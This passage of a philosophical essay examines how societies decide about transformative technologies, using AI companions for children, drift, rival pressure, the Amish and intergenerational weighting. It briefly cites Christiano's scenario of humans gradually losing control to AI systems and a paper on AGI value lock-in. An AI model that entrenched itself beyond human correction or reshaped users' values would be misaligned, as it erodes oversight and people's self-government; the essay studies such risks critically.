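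Self-government is an imperfect substitute, though, because the children whom companions will affect most cannot vote. Adult voters may also have trouble giving informed consent. The Center for Humane Technology asks what meaningful informed consent would be when a technology alters the preferences people need to decide whether to use it. One answer it considers, drawn from the religion scholar James Carse's writing about games that people play in order to keep playing, is that people should choose whatever allows the game to continue. For a democracy, that could mean ensuring that later citizens can still argue about companions and get rid of them. This is a sensible minimum, but a country could meet it by either accepting or refusing companions.

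### Whether shared evidence is enough

There is a good argument that Paul's problem mostly disappears in public decisions. Her argument applies to people who base a choice on what their own lives would be like, and governments should not choose that way. They should respect people's rights and use evidence about health, safety and education that any citizen can check. For example, legislators can support a ban on companions passing children's secrets to advertisers because it protects the children's privacy, without knowing what it is like to confide in a companion.

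Governments also deal with large numbers of people, which makes some predictions easier. A health ministry planning for 100,000 births, for example, does not face Moss's problem of not knowing which group of mothers one belongs to. If half of all mothers find giving birth miraculous and the mix of mothers stays the same, the ministry can expect about 50,000 of them to find it miraculous without knowing which ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that social trends can be predictable even when individuals are not.

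This is convincing for a vaccine, because people with very different values agree that fewer deaths are better. It is less convincing for AI companions, because people's values affect what they think the government should measure. Suppose a ten-year trial finds that the share of children who say they are lonely falls from 20% to 10%, while the time they spend with friends falls from 12 hours a week to 6. Today's parents might care more about the lost time with friends, and the children more about feeling less lonely. The survey questions could also change their meaning, since a child who agrees with the statement "I have someone to talk to" may be thinking of the companion.

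Paul and Healy, in *Transformative Treatments*, describe a further limit on what trials can show. They imagine psychologists who randomly divide students into two groups and have a vampire bite everyone in one of them. The bitten students all say that their lives are richer and that they would never go back. The psychologists can conclude that the bite caused this enthusiasm, but they cannot tell whether it revealed a preference the students already had or replaced their old preferences.

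Their more realistic example is an introductory economics course. Suppose students randomly assigned to it become more selfish than those who do not take it. The course may have indoctrinated them, or it may have helped them see what they had wanted all along, and either would produce the same result. Asking the students would not settle which happened, because indoctrinated students might also say that the course had taught them to think clearly.

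Paul and Healy go further, arguing that if a treatment replaces people's core preferences, the untreated group is no longer a proper comparison. Their claim seems too strong for outcomes such as sleep or reading ability, since a trial could still show how companions affected them. But the change in preferences is a serious problem if the government wants to use the children's satisfaction as evidence that companions gave them what they wanted.

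Shared evidence can therefore settle some decisions about transformative technologies. If children with companions slept badly, learned less and had more accidents, today's parents and the children could agree that this counted against companions. The difficulty returns if companions do no harm by any standard both generations share, and the decision depends on how much time children should spend with each other.

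### People who refuse

In other ways the problem is worse for a society. Someone deciding whether to have a child can ask thousands of parents. There are only about 200 countries, and they differ in income, religion and much else, so even a country that adopts companions late may learn little from its neighbours' experience. If companions spread everywhere within a few years, no country without them will be left for comparison.

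People who refuse a technology may still be affected by it. A person who turns down Dracula's offer stays human, but a family that refuses an AI companion lives among families that have accepted one. Their daughter may find that her classmates would rather go home to their companions than play with her. Her parents have kept their values but cannot give her the childhood they wanted. Social norms can also bind people who never accepted them. Nickel gives the example of a Scandinavian language whose speakers largely dropped the formal "you" in the 1970s, which left people who valued formality little choice but to go along.

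According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that we have a duty not to interfere when other people choose a transformative experience in order to discover who they will become. This duty is hard to apply to a society's choice, because banning companions would interfere with families who want to discover what life with companions is like, but allowing them changes life for the families who refuse.

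Sparrow (2008) uses a story in *Talkin' 'Bout a (Nanotechnological) Revolution* to show why consent matters. A bearded man appears on a talk show and announces a revolution that will make everyone wealthy, heal the planet and improve human nature. Under questioning, he admits that tens of thousands of people will lose their jobs and that some may die. Nobody elected his group, and he says it could not stand for election because the public is not educated enough to decide such things. Most viewers would want somebody to stop him. Sparrow based the man's speech on what people had written about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules.

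One reason Sparrow considers for treating a technological revolution differently from a political one is that the promises made for the technology are probably exaggerated. Sparrow has some sympathy with this, because most people in rich countries still commute to work for somebody else, as they did 40 years earlier. But people who believe that a technology will transform society cannot use this argument. If they are right, Sparrow argues, they should have to wait until the public has decided democratically whether it wants the change. Believing that everyone will be better off does not exempt them, since political revolutionaries usually believe that too.

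Sparrow's argument also counts against a government that relies on later approval, because people who approve in 30 years have not consented now. But a majority vote does not establish everyone's consent either. If 55% of voters choose AI companions, the other 45% will have to live in the society that results. Voters in a democracy are expected to accept losing, partly because they can try to persuade others and win next time. Winning them over is harder after a transformative choice. If the losers' children grow up attached to companions, the losing side will have many fewer future supporters. A ban could have a similar effect on the other side, because children who grow up without companions may never see why anyone wanted them.

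### Winning over the opponents

One way to avoid overruling the 45% is to change their minds first. In *Introducing transformative technologies into democratic societies*, Clarke and Roache (2012) consider a democratic government with mainly liberal values and a population divided between liberals and conservatives. The technologies at issue include cloning, stem cell research and technologies that could make people stronger, faster or more resistant to disease. Many liberals think such technologies would help people lead better lives, while many conservatives worry about the consequences.

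Clarke and Roache use research in moral psychology to explain the intuitions and emotions behind the conservative objections. They show how a government could introduce small changes to social practices that would weaken those objections over the long term and make consensus easier to reach.

This has some advantages over going ahead after narrowly winning a vote. People have time to get used to each step, and fewer end up living with a technology they hate. Some objections may also come from unfamiliarity. For example, many people felt uneasy about test-tube babies in the 1970s, and far fewer do now.

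But a consensus produced in this way is poor evidence that the government was right. Suppose 45% of citizens support AI companions at first. The government puts simple talking toys in nurseries and later gives schoolchildren conversational homework helpers, and after 15 years support has risen to 65%. Parliament then approves companions by a comfortable majority. Some of the new supporters may have learned something about the technology and others may simply have got used to it, but we can't tell from the vote how many belong to each group. If the government intended this result, it used preference shaping to get the consent it needed.

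The conservatives also differ from Callard's Gina, who chose her music class and could leave it. They don't consider their objections a defect, and they did not sign up for anything.

A defender of Clarke and Roache could reply that governments influence people's values all the time, for example through schools and anti-smoking campaigns. They do, and it would be unreasonable to object to every such policy. But suppose a conservative government studied the emotions behind liberal enthusiasm for enhancement and introduced small changes to weaken it. Liberals who would object to that need to explain why their own government may do the same to conservatives. They might say, perhaps correctly, that the conservative objections are mistaken, but then they could try to persuade conservatives openly. A programme that would fail if the government announced its purpose is hard to reconcile with collective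 self-government.

### Which parts of the framework apply to societies

The conflict between present and later values arises for societies in much the same way as it does for persons. A country that adopts AI companions because its future citizens will be glad of them is relying on approval that the companions will have helped to produce. It is also still hard to know in advance what a new life will be like, but the people who will have to live it are often not the ones who decide.

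Other parts of the framework do not carry over. A society has no experience of its own that legislators need to imagine, and no single self that survives the change and looks back on it. Its values can also change completely without anyone having a transformative experience.

The problems of authenticity and of assigning values both carry over to societies, but in a different form. For a society, authenticity depends on whether citizens can influence the decision and later reconsider it, rather than on whether they can imagine the outcome for themselves. Shared evidence can replace much of the private valuation that Paul describes, but citizens still have to decide what to measure, and a technology may change their views about that. People who decline a transformative experience can usually keep the life they have, but citizens may lose theirs even if they vote against a technology.

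## Technologies adopted without a decision

In most of the examples so far, a country decides whether to accept AI companions, but few of the technologies that changed people's values were adopted through a national decision. Dutch women and their doctors decided about the pill one prescription at a time. Few legislatures, if any, debated whether teenagers should carry smartphones before most teenagers had them. Chang points out that an event can transform a person whether or not they chose it. A society can likewise acquire new values without having made a transformative choice.

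### Opting, converting and drifting

Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three ways of entering a new life. Someone who opts knows that their decision will transform their beliefs and values and cannot be undone, and believes they could choose either way. The life they reject keeps a "shadow presence", and they may later judge their own life against it. One example is King Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, finds the same features in Ullmann-Margalit's later paper, *Big Decisions*.

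People who convert also know that their lives are about to change, but they do not feel that they are choosing. The new life seems to them the only possible one, and they come to see the old one as wrong. Conversion can also be political, as when people have converted to communism or away from it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes converts as "coercively moved" into new values. In Ullmann-Margalit's account, by contrast, converts feel compelled, but nobody else has to pressure them.

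People who drift make a series of decisions without noticing that any of them is big. They may end up locked into a marriage or a career that they never definitely chose. Love often grows this way too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, smiling at a new acquaintance, or having coffee or dinner with them, doesn't transform anyone, but decades later the relationship has changed both people.

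The categories of opting, converting and drifting were meant for personal decisions, but they can also apply to societies. A country would opt for AI companions if its citizens understood that companions might change their idea of friendship, knew they could refuse, and accepted them anyway. It would convert if people came to feel that companions were inevitable and that raising children without them had been a kind of neglect. It would drift if it approved a talking toy, then a reading tutor, then a bedtime companion, and nobody thought of any of these as a decision about friendship.

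A country that opted for a technology would remember the alternative it rejected and could compare its new life with that. People who drifted into the technology have no rejected alternative to remember, while those who converted remember the alternative mainly as a mistake.

Ullmann-Margalit suspects that people find opting hard to face. They may pretend that a big decision is an ordinary one, or concentrate on one option until it seems inevitable. Governments can avoid decisions about technology in both ways. A ministry can keep extending a pilot scheme and never have to ask parliament for a final decision. A minister can say that companions are coming anyway instead of arguing that they are good.

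### Five small steps

Drift can lead people to a result they would have refused at the start, even if they approve of each step when they take it. In an invented example, families introduce AI companions in five steps. After each step, they get used to it and rate all five steps 3 points higher than before.

| Step | Value by the original standards | Shift so far | Value when families decide |
|---|---|---|---|
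| A talking toy for rainy afternoons | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A story from the companion every night | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| The companion settles quarrels | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| Children take everyday worries to it | −7 | 9 | 2 |
| Children confide in it before anyone else | −10 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | −20 | | 10 |

Families value each step at 2 when they decide on it, so they always accept. But if someone had offered them all five steps at the start, they would have valued the package at −20 and refused. They would have accepted only the toy. The total of 10 in the last column adds up five judgements made by five different standards, so it does not represent anyone's judgement of the whole.

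After the last step, the families' values have shifted by 15 points in all. If they now look back and judge all five steps, they get:

−20 + 5 × 15 = 55

The families strongly approve of a result they would once have rejected. These figures do not show that anything has gone wrong. The families may have become less sensitive to a real loss, or they may have learned at each step that their fears were exaggerated.

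Taking small steps can also be a sensible way to make a big decision. Ullmann-Margalit recommends it where possible, for example by living with someone before marrying them. The couple know what they are trying to find out, and either can still leave. The families in the example could also go back after any step by putting the companion in a cupboard. They keep going because each time they consider going back, they no longer want to.

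### Pressure from rivals

People can also adopt a technology while knowing exactly what they will lose. Clarke and Whittlestone argue in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) that competition has shaped history more than deliberate attempts to follow human values. Farming societies could feed more people and gradually killed off hunter-gatherers who did not take up farming. States that failed to industrialise fell behind those that did.

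Suppose two rival countries are considering whether to let AI command their armies. Each values the outcome at 3 if neither does and at 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each country is better off adopting the technology whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival abstains and 1 instead of 0 if the rival adopts. Both therefore adopt it and end up with 1 instead of the 3 they would have preferred, even if their values never change.

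In Clarke and Whittlestone's example, Japan largely eliminated firearms, and a social order dominated by samurai lasted for more than 200 years. After 1853, the threat of Western colonisation forced Japan to take up firearms again, along with other Western customs and institutions, even though these conflicted with the values of its elite.

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese armies used them in large numbers in the civil wars that followed. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ended those wars, restricted gun-making in the seventeenth century, and in peacetime there was little demand for better weapons. Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun* made famous the story that Japan gave up guns, but the historian David Howell has since shown that villagers kept many of them to protect their crops from wild animals. Japan also began rearming before American warships arrived in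 1853. Britain's victories over China in the Opium War had alarmed Japanese officials, and in 1841 Takashima Shūhan demonstrated Western gunnery near the shogun's capital.

The example still works with these corrections. The shoguns could neglect guns as long as no rival seriously threatened them, and they lost that freedom when Western navies came close. Many samurai then wanted Western weapons to keep Westerners out and preserve their own way of life. But the government that took power in 1868, led largely by former samurai, introduced conscription in 1873 and banned most samurai from wearing swords in public in 1876. Few of the people who had called for better cannon in the 1850s would have chosen these measures. The new government also promised in its founding oath to abandon the "evil customs" of the past, so a change that began under pressure from rivals had come to resemble a conversion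 to new values.

### Early ignorance and late control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem for governments that want to steer a technology, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is fairly easy to change, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

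Clarke and Whittlestone list this among several reasons why governments struggle to keep up with new technology. Companies also know more about their products than regulators do, can pay higher salaries, and often lobby to keep rules that benefit them.

A scenario from the AI researcher Paul Christiano illustrates how control could become harder over time. Police forces, businesses and legislatures hand more and more decisions to AI systems because those that refuse fall behind. At first the results look good; reported crime falls, for instance. Meanwhile, society spends less on training people to do the work. When somebody suggests taking the decisions back, others can reasonably reply that the country can no longer afford to.

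Changing values add a further problem. Collingridge's dilemma is about people who can see that a technology is doing harm but find it hard to stop. In a 2019 paper on Google Glass, Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek pointed out that by the time people know a technology's effects, it may have changed the values they use to judge those effects. In the five-step example, families do not know at the start where the steps will lead. By the end they know, and they could still put the companion away, but they no longer see a reason to.

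### How the Amish decide

Some communities see even ordinary devices as possible threats to their way of life and decide together whether to adopt them. The best-known are the Old Order Amish, Christian communities in North America with around 400,000 members. Each local congregation has its own rules, called the Ordnung, which its members reaffirm twice a year before communion. When considering a new device, they give less weight to its usefulness than to how it would affect their families, their church and their reliance on their neighbours.

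Amish churches in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from homes around 1910. Later they allowed several families to share a telephone in a shed outside. A farmer could then call a vet, but nobody would chat on the telephone all evening instead of visiting a friend. Similarly, most Amish people will ride in a car but are not allowed to own one, because car owners could easily live and work far from the rest of the congregation.

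Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who has visited Amish communities, describes how the Amish test a device. Someone who wants to try it asks the bishop, who may agree on condition that the person gives it up if it proves harmful. The neighbours then watch how it affects that person's family and work.

The Amish approach to technology is close to opting. The Amish know a device could change them and believe they can refuse it. They also have a constant reminder of the life they turned down, because their neighbours are living it. The main difference is that they try to keep the decision reversible, whereas a person who opts cannot go back.

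A modern country could not easily copy the Amish. Amish adults have chosen baptism into a church with a shared idea of a good life, so they have an agreed standard for judging a telephone. A country in which 60% of adults oppose AI companions and 40% support them has no such standard. Amish congregations are also small enough for neighbours to notice what a device does to a family, and they enforce their rules partly by shunning members who break them, which a liberal state could not do to its citizens. Finally, the Amish depend on other people to drive them, treat them in hospital and defend the country, so they can refuse many technologies without facing the kind of pressure that Japan faced.

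Their method also relies on present values, so it could lead them to reject a change that their grandchildren would have been right to welcome. It does not fully prevent drift either. In some communities, people first kept telephones at the end of the lane, then in the workshop, and now carry them in their pockets.

### Who decides about AI

No single body decides about AI for a whole society. Developers decide what to build, when to release it and how an AI companion will answer a lonely child. They also feel pressure from each other. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic also held back some of their own training in 2026.

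Governments can ban or delay a product, but they have rivals too. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposes slowing down because China might gain an advantage. This is the same reasoning as in the example of the two armies. It may be correct, but it does not follow that Americans want the result.

Employers decide how AI will change many people's working lives. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine driverless trucks running on the motorway day and night. He has little say in whether that happens. If one haulage company cuts its costs by replacing its drivers, the others will have a strong reason to do the same.

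Users decide for themselves, but usually about one product at a time. A footnote in *Big Decisions* notes that marriage is rare in one person's life but common in society, so institutions could use incentives to influence how such decisions turn out. Similarly, a family might decide about an AI companion only once, while the manufacturer can observe a million families' decisions and adjust the free trial accordingly.

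Surveys suggest that many people dislike the overall result. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 American adults polled in late September thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 39% said they could trust neither main party to handle AI well, so many of them may not have known how to vote for a slower pace.

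The poll does not show that most Americans would refuse AI if they had the choice. Someone can think AI is developing too fast because they fear for their job, want safety rules first, or dislike what it is doing to their children, and the question about pace does not separate these reasons.

Local people sometimes have more say over data centres, the large computing centres that AI requires. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections. Opponents commonly object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

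When a town refuses a data centre, it makes a public decision, and if enough towns did the same, they could slow AI down. But towns object because of how a data centre would affect the people living near it, not because of how AI might change their values. Refusing the data centre also doesn't stop the town's children from talking to AI companions that run on computers in another state.

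## Weighing the values of earlier and later generations

A legislature that can decide about AI companions has to settle how much later citizens' opinions matter. Suppose that people rate each outcome for the country from 0 to 10, and that both generations use the scale in the same way. The second assumption is generous, since it is hard to compare even the ratings of one person's earlier and later selves.

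| | Adopting companions | Declining them |
|---|---|---|
| Present values | 3 | 7 |
| Values of people who grow up with companions | 8 | 2 |

There are four main ways to use these figures:

- Present values decide, so the country declines.
- Later values decide, so it adopts.
- The country aggregates both sets of values, and the result depends on the weights.
- The country may do only what both generations would accept, which seems to rule out both options.

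People will hold the later values in the table only if the country adopts companions. If it declines, people in 30 years will presumably judge much as today's adults do and rate declining at 7. Each path therefore produces people who approve of it, so a rule of following later values can't settle the choice until somebody has already made it.

This also affects the rule that both generations must accept the outcome. If the country declines, nobody grows up with the values that would condemn that choice, so declining satisfies the rule. Adopting fails because today's adults reject it. For a simple yes-or-no question, the rule therefore amounts to deciding by present values. It is more useful when compromises are available. A compromise might be companions that help with homework but discourage children from confiding in them. Today's parents might rate these companions 7.5, and the children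 who grew up with them might rate them 8, so both generations could prefer them to none.

### Judging by present values

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that people should judge human enhancement by their present values. As Blackford explains, Agar holds that members of one species can properly value experiences that have no value for members of another, and that humans should evaluate enhancement by human standards. On this view, it does not matter that radically enhanced people would be glad of what they had become, because the people making the choice are not enhanced.

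Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, summarises what Agar thinks people would lose through radical enhancement. They might find their earlier lives boring and forget much of them. Sport might matter less to ordinary people, who value athletic feats they can relate to. Agar accepts that enhanced people could learn to value other things, but thinks we should judge by our current values, not by those we might acquire.

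Blackford agrees that we can choose only by present values, but doubts that this means we should stay as we are. Humans generally care about their own children and the survival of their society, but their other values vary widely. Many also resent ageing and other human limits, so human values may themselves favour going beyond them. Present values would clearly rule out a change in values only if they included a wish never to change, and Blackford thinks few people have that wish.

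This reply answers a general fear of change, but it helps less with a particular change that people can foresee. A mother may be happy for her grandchildren to have ideals she cannot imagine, and still not want them to think of human friends as unreliable. Her openness to change may raise her rating of companions from 3 to 4, or not at all.

The results of judging by present values also depend on how often people do it. Brennan suggests reaching radical enhancement through a series of moderate enhancements, with each generation judging the next one by the values it then holds. To prevent any individual from changing radically, Brennan would measure people's abilities from the age of two and give them some enhancements before birth or in infancy. No one would then have to give up values they held as an adult, but the last generation could still be as far from the first as Agar feared. Brennan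 regards this as an answer to Agar, but it succeeds only if the harm lies in individuals losing their values rather than in those values disappearing. The families who accepted AI companions in five steps also judged by present values each time, and they ended up with something they would originally have refused.

Blackford's point about sexual taboos is another objection to letting present values decide. If our ancestors had foreseen that the taboos would decline and had judged this strictly by their own values, they might have prevented it. But the objection relies on our being glad that the taboos declined, so it works only if approval after the fact should be given some weight.

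### Being glad afterwards

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when after-the-fact approval is a good guide to what to do. One evening Harman has to choose between working on a paper and going to the cinema. She realises that if she works, she will be glad the next day, and concludes that she should work. This seems sensible. But the same reasoning implies that a 14-year-old girl who is wondering whether to have a baby should conceive now, because if she does, she will love the child and be glad she did it, and hardly anyone would accept that conclusion.

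One explanation is that the girl will be glad either way. If she waits until her twenties, she will love the child she has then and be glad she waited. The two predictions cancel out, as they do in the table. Harman agrees that this reveals a mistake, but doesn't think it fully explains what is wrong. When people expect to be glad whatever they do, they often conclude that both options are reasonable, but having a baby at 14 is not reasonable.

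Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if you can reasonably predict that you will reasonably prefer something later, and you will be no worse informed and no worse a judge by then, you should prefer it now. The corresponding principle for beliefs is plausible, because we aim to believe what is true and the truth stays the same. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because we come to love different people. A young mother can think it would have been better to wait to have a child and still reasonably prefer a world that contains her child. Her reason is her love for the child, which she did not have before she conceived.

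According to Harman, being glad afterwards is usually good evidence that a choice was right. For example, she will be glad she worked on a paper because working on it was the better choice. Gladness is not good evidence if it would be unreasonable or based on misleading information, or if it comes from love for someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

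The last two conditions probably apply to AI companions. A woman of 33 who has confided in one since she was three may love it and be unable to see herself in the person she would have been without it. Her approval need not be mistaken, but legislators can learn little from it about whether they should have adopted companions.

Harman has an example that counts against settling the matter by which generation approves more strongly. A mother of four is only just managing to combine her family with her career, and a fifth child would make all of them considerably worse off. She will be passionately glad if she has the child, but only mildly glad of her prudence if she doesn't. The stronger feeling does not make it right to have the child. In the table, people with companions give their own situation 8, while people without them give theirs 7. The 8 may likewise reflect people's attachment to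 their companions, since few people feel as strongly about the absence of a product.

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, considers decisions that people make on behalf of others, which are closer to the decisions a legislator makes. In one of her examples, taken from the journalist A. J. Liebling, an elderly clown from the Fratellini family told French television viewers that his father had broken his legs in childhood to make him walk comically, and he blessed his father for it. The son's gratitude does not justify what the father did.

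Howard thinks approval can count even if the decision itself produced it. Piano lessons help to cause a child's later love of music, but the grown child can give good reasons for valuing music that do not mention the lessons. John Rawls came close to the view Howard rejects, that such approval never counts. He imagined a psychiatrist who changes one of a patient's philosophical beliefs through a forced treatment, and argued that the patient's later endorsement of the treatment is irrelevant.

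Howard proposes comparing the attitudes people would have under each available option. If a child would reasonably be glad to have had piano lessons, and would reasonably regret not having had them, that supports giving the lessons. If the child would be glad either way, the parents have to decide on other grounds. The clown would also have been glad if his legs had not been broken, and nobody could suspect that he was glad only as a way of coping with a restricted life.

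Harman and Howard agree that whether or not parents choose a cochlear implant for a deaf child, the child may grow up to be glad of the decision, and reasonably so. Harman thinks the parents should choose the implant because she thinks being deaf is worse than being able to hear. Howard rejects that assumption, as do many deaf people. Since the child's later approval doesn't favor either choice, the parents have to ask which life is better, and people disagree about that.

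The figures in the table do not settle the question of AI companions under Howard's test. Evidence of regret could change that. It would support adoption if many adults who grew up without companions wished they had had them, and would count heavily against adoption if adults raised with companions wished they had not been. Such regret seems more informative than approval, because these people would be criticising the way of life that formed their own values. But Harman leaves open the possibility that regret can also mislead, if an experience gives people an aversion that does not reflect what was best.

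### Counting the people who come later

Aggregation avoids having to choose one generation's values over the other's. It works much like Pettigrew's method for one person's earlier and later selves, with people in place of selves. Suppose that ten people live later for each person alive now, and everyone counts equally. If the country adopts companions, the average rating is:

(1 × 3 + 10 × 8) ÷ 11 ≈ 7.5

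If the country declines the technology, the ten later people share today's values and also rate declining at 7, so the average is 7, slightly below the average for adopting. Scoring declining at (1 × 7 + 10 × 2) ÷ 11 ≈ 2.5 would be a mistake, because that counts complaints that nobody would make if the country declined.

The result depends on how much weight the present generation gets. If its weight is *w*, adopting scores:

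3*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 5*w*

This falls below 7 when *w* is greater than 0.2. With ten later people for each present one, *w* is only 1/11, or about 0.09. With four, *w* is 0.2 and the options tie. Legislators who look only one generation ahead would probably decline, while those who look several generations ahead would adopt. The further ahead they look, the closer they come to letting later values decide everything.

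Looking further ahead also makes it less safe to assume that values will change only once. Suppose three of the ten later people rate companions at 8, but the other seven belong to a generation that has turned against them and rates them at 4. The average for adopting is then:

(1 × 3 + 3 × 8 + 7 × 4) ÷ 11 = 5

Declining is now clearly better if people without companions would have gone on rating their situation at 7.

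The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions David Boonin's view, which few philosophers share, that the preferences of the dead still matter. If we counted five past people for each present one, and they would have judged as today's adults do, adopting would score (6 × 3 + 10 × 8) ÷ 16 ≈ 6.1 and lose. Most people would give the dead much less weight, but anyone defending a rule that counts everyone equally needs a reason to leave them out.

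A more serious problem is that aggregation can favour creating people who are easily satisfied. Imagine that a manufacturer offers a second kind of companion, which teaches children to expect almost nothing from other people. Today's adults are appalled and rate it at 0. The people who grow up with it rate it at 9, because nobody ever disappoints them. It scores:

(1 × 0 + 10 × 9) ÷ 11 ≈ 8.2

The companion that today's adults find most objectionable now beats both the original one and having none.

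Frischmann and Selinger (2020), in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, describe an extreme version of this problem. They adapt Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives anyone who plugs in whatever experiences they want. In their version, a network of smart devices covers the Earth and gives everyone as much happiness as possible at the lowest cost, and nobody can opt out. They point out that the cheapest way to make billions of people happy is to lower their expectations, but admit that the network might instead produce happy sages if more demanding pleasures brought enough extra happiness to justify the expense.

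Not everyone thinks such a world would be wrong. When Frischmann and Selinger put the case to the philosopher Peter Singer, he replied that optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be worth more than democracy. But Singer was talking about happiness, which people either feel or don't. The ratings in the table measure how well an outcome meets people's standards, and it is much less clear that lowering a standard makes anything better. Legislators could give less weight to ratings that rest on lowered standards, but they would need a way to tell these adaptive preferences from wiser ones.

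Paul's complaint that Pettigrew treats a person's later selves as strangers has little force here, because most people in later generations are other people. But this also makes present values harder to protect. Pettigrew suggested that people may give more weight to later selves who share more of their present values. That seems reasonable within one life, since we can be loyal to our own projects, but a legislature would find it much harder to justify giving future citizens less weight because they would disagree with today's majority.

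### People who would not otherwise exist

The calculations so far have assumed that the same people would be born whatever the country chose, which is almost certainly false. Each of us developed from a particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A technology that affects how people spend their evenings, whom they meet and when they have children will soon affect who is born. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asked how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. A few generations after the country adopted AI companions, it might be that nobody alive would have existed if the country had rejected them.

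This leads to what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A man born 80 years after the decision might think companions have made people lonely and wish his country had refused them. He cannot say the decision made him worse off, because he would not have existed without it. If his life is worth living, it is hard to see how the decision harmed him, even if it was a bad one.

The problem affects approval as well as complaint. People who are glad to exist, or glad that their children do, have a reason to be glad of whatever led to those births. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses a similar objection to relying on what parents say about parenthood, that they will be thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist. Adults born long after the country adopted companions might have the same difficulty judging that decision.

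The first children to have companions are in a different position, because a three-year-old who is already alive when companions arrive will be the same individual with or without one, although perhaps with a very different character. If companions harm her, she has an ordinary complaint against the people who gave her one, but her great-grandchildren probably will not have that kind of complaint.

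Parfit thought we should compare outcomes without asking whether they are worse for any particular person. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This explains why the 14-year-old should wait to have a child, even though the child she has later will be a different one. It would also explain why it is bad to adopt a technology that gives later people shorter and sicker lives.

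But Parfit's comparison needs a standard for deciding who is worse off. Shorter lives are a loss by nearly everyone's standard. If the only difference is that one population confides in companions and the other in friends, each will probably think its own way of life is better. The non-identity problem already means that the later people have no personal complaint, and when values change, there is also no shared standard on which to base an objection instead.

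Companions could also affect how many people are born. Suppose that adopting them leads to smaller families, so that nine later people live for each present one instead of ten. The average rating is still higher if the country adopts:

(3 + 9 × 8) ÷ 10 = 7.5

But adopting gives a total of 75, while declining gives 11 × 7 = 77. People who care about the average should therefore adopt, and people who care about the total should decline. Population ethicists have argued for decades about which of these matters, if either does.

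People born later never held the old values, unlike Rawls's patient, who had a belief and lost it. Someone in favour of adoption might therefore say that it overrides nobody's values. That is not enough to justify adoption, because the same could be said of the second kind of companion, which teaches children to expect almost nothing from anyone.

### One generation's power over the next

The writer C. S. Lewis thought that the power to shape later generations was the most important thing about new technology. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argues that what we call humanity's power over nature is really power that some people have over others, using nature as the instrument. His examples are the aeroplane, the radio and contraception. Over long periods, he argues, this becomes the power of earlier generations over later ones.

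C. S. Lewis rejects the idea that each generation will be more powerful than the last. He argues that if one generation could make its descendants whatever it liked, they would be weaker than their ancestors even if they inherited wonderful machines, because their ancestors would have already decided how the machines would be used. Normally, each generation limits the power of the previous one by changing what it inherits. Lewis fears a single age that breaks with its own past and then fixes the values of everyone who comes after it. Within that age, he expects a few hundred people to decide for billions.

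C. S. Lewis accepts that teachers have always tried to shape children. But he thinks earlier teachers passed on a morality that bound the teachers too, and that stubborn mothers, nurses and children defeated most of their grander plans. The people he calls the Conditioners would have techniques that worked, and would choose what kind of conscience to produce. They could not appeal to duty or goodness, since these would be among the things they were designing, so they would have to follow their own impulses. Lewis accepts some moral change. He compares legitimate reformers to a great poet who alters a language from within, and contrasts them with a theorist who wants to rebuild it for efficiency.

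His claim about impulse depends on his belief that there is one objective morality, which he calls the Tao, and that people who step outside it have no reason left to prefer anything. Many philosophers would deny this. Parents who think evolution explains why they love their children can still act out of love for them. But his point about power does not depend on the Tao, because even kind and sincere legislators would be deciding what later people come to value.

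The usual reply is that refusing a technology shapes later people too. If the country bans AI companions, its children will probably grow up valuing human confidants, partly because adults arranged things that way. They will not have consented to this, just as children raised with AI companions would not have consented to having them. C. S. Lewis would have to agree, since he says that every generation exercises power over its successors. Frischmann and Selinger also accept that earlier generations shaped the values that make people resist their machine, but they answer that this does not make it easier to decide what to build.

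The reply shows that declining companions is not neutral, but not that both choices exercise equal power. A child without a companion picks up values from parents, teachers, friends and books, which often conflict. If most children confided in companions from two or three manufacturers, a small number of people could influence what millions of them heard about loyalty or forgiveness, and those children would have fewer other views to compare with what they were told. This is a reason to worry about who controls companions rather than about technology as such. Companions from many independent makers might expose a child to more points of view than a village with one school and one church does. A government that banned companions while imposing a uniform moral education could leave children with fewer.

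Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes something close to the dominant age that C. S. Lewis feared. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. The paper argues that institutions based on AGI could feasibly pursue a fixed set of values for at least millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set them up and let them defend themselves. This claim is mainly about what is possible rather than what is likely.

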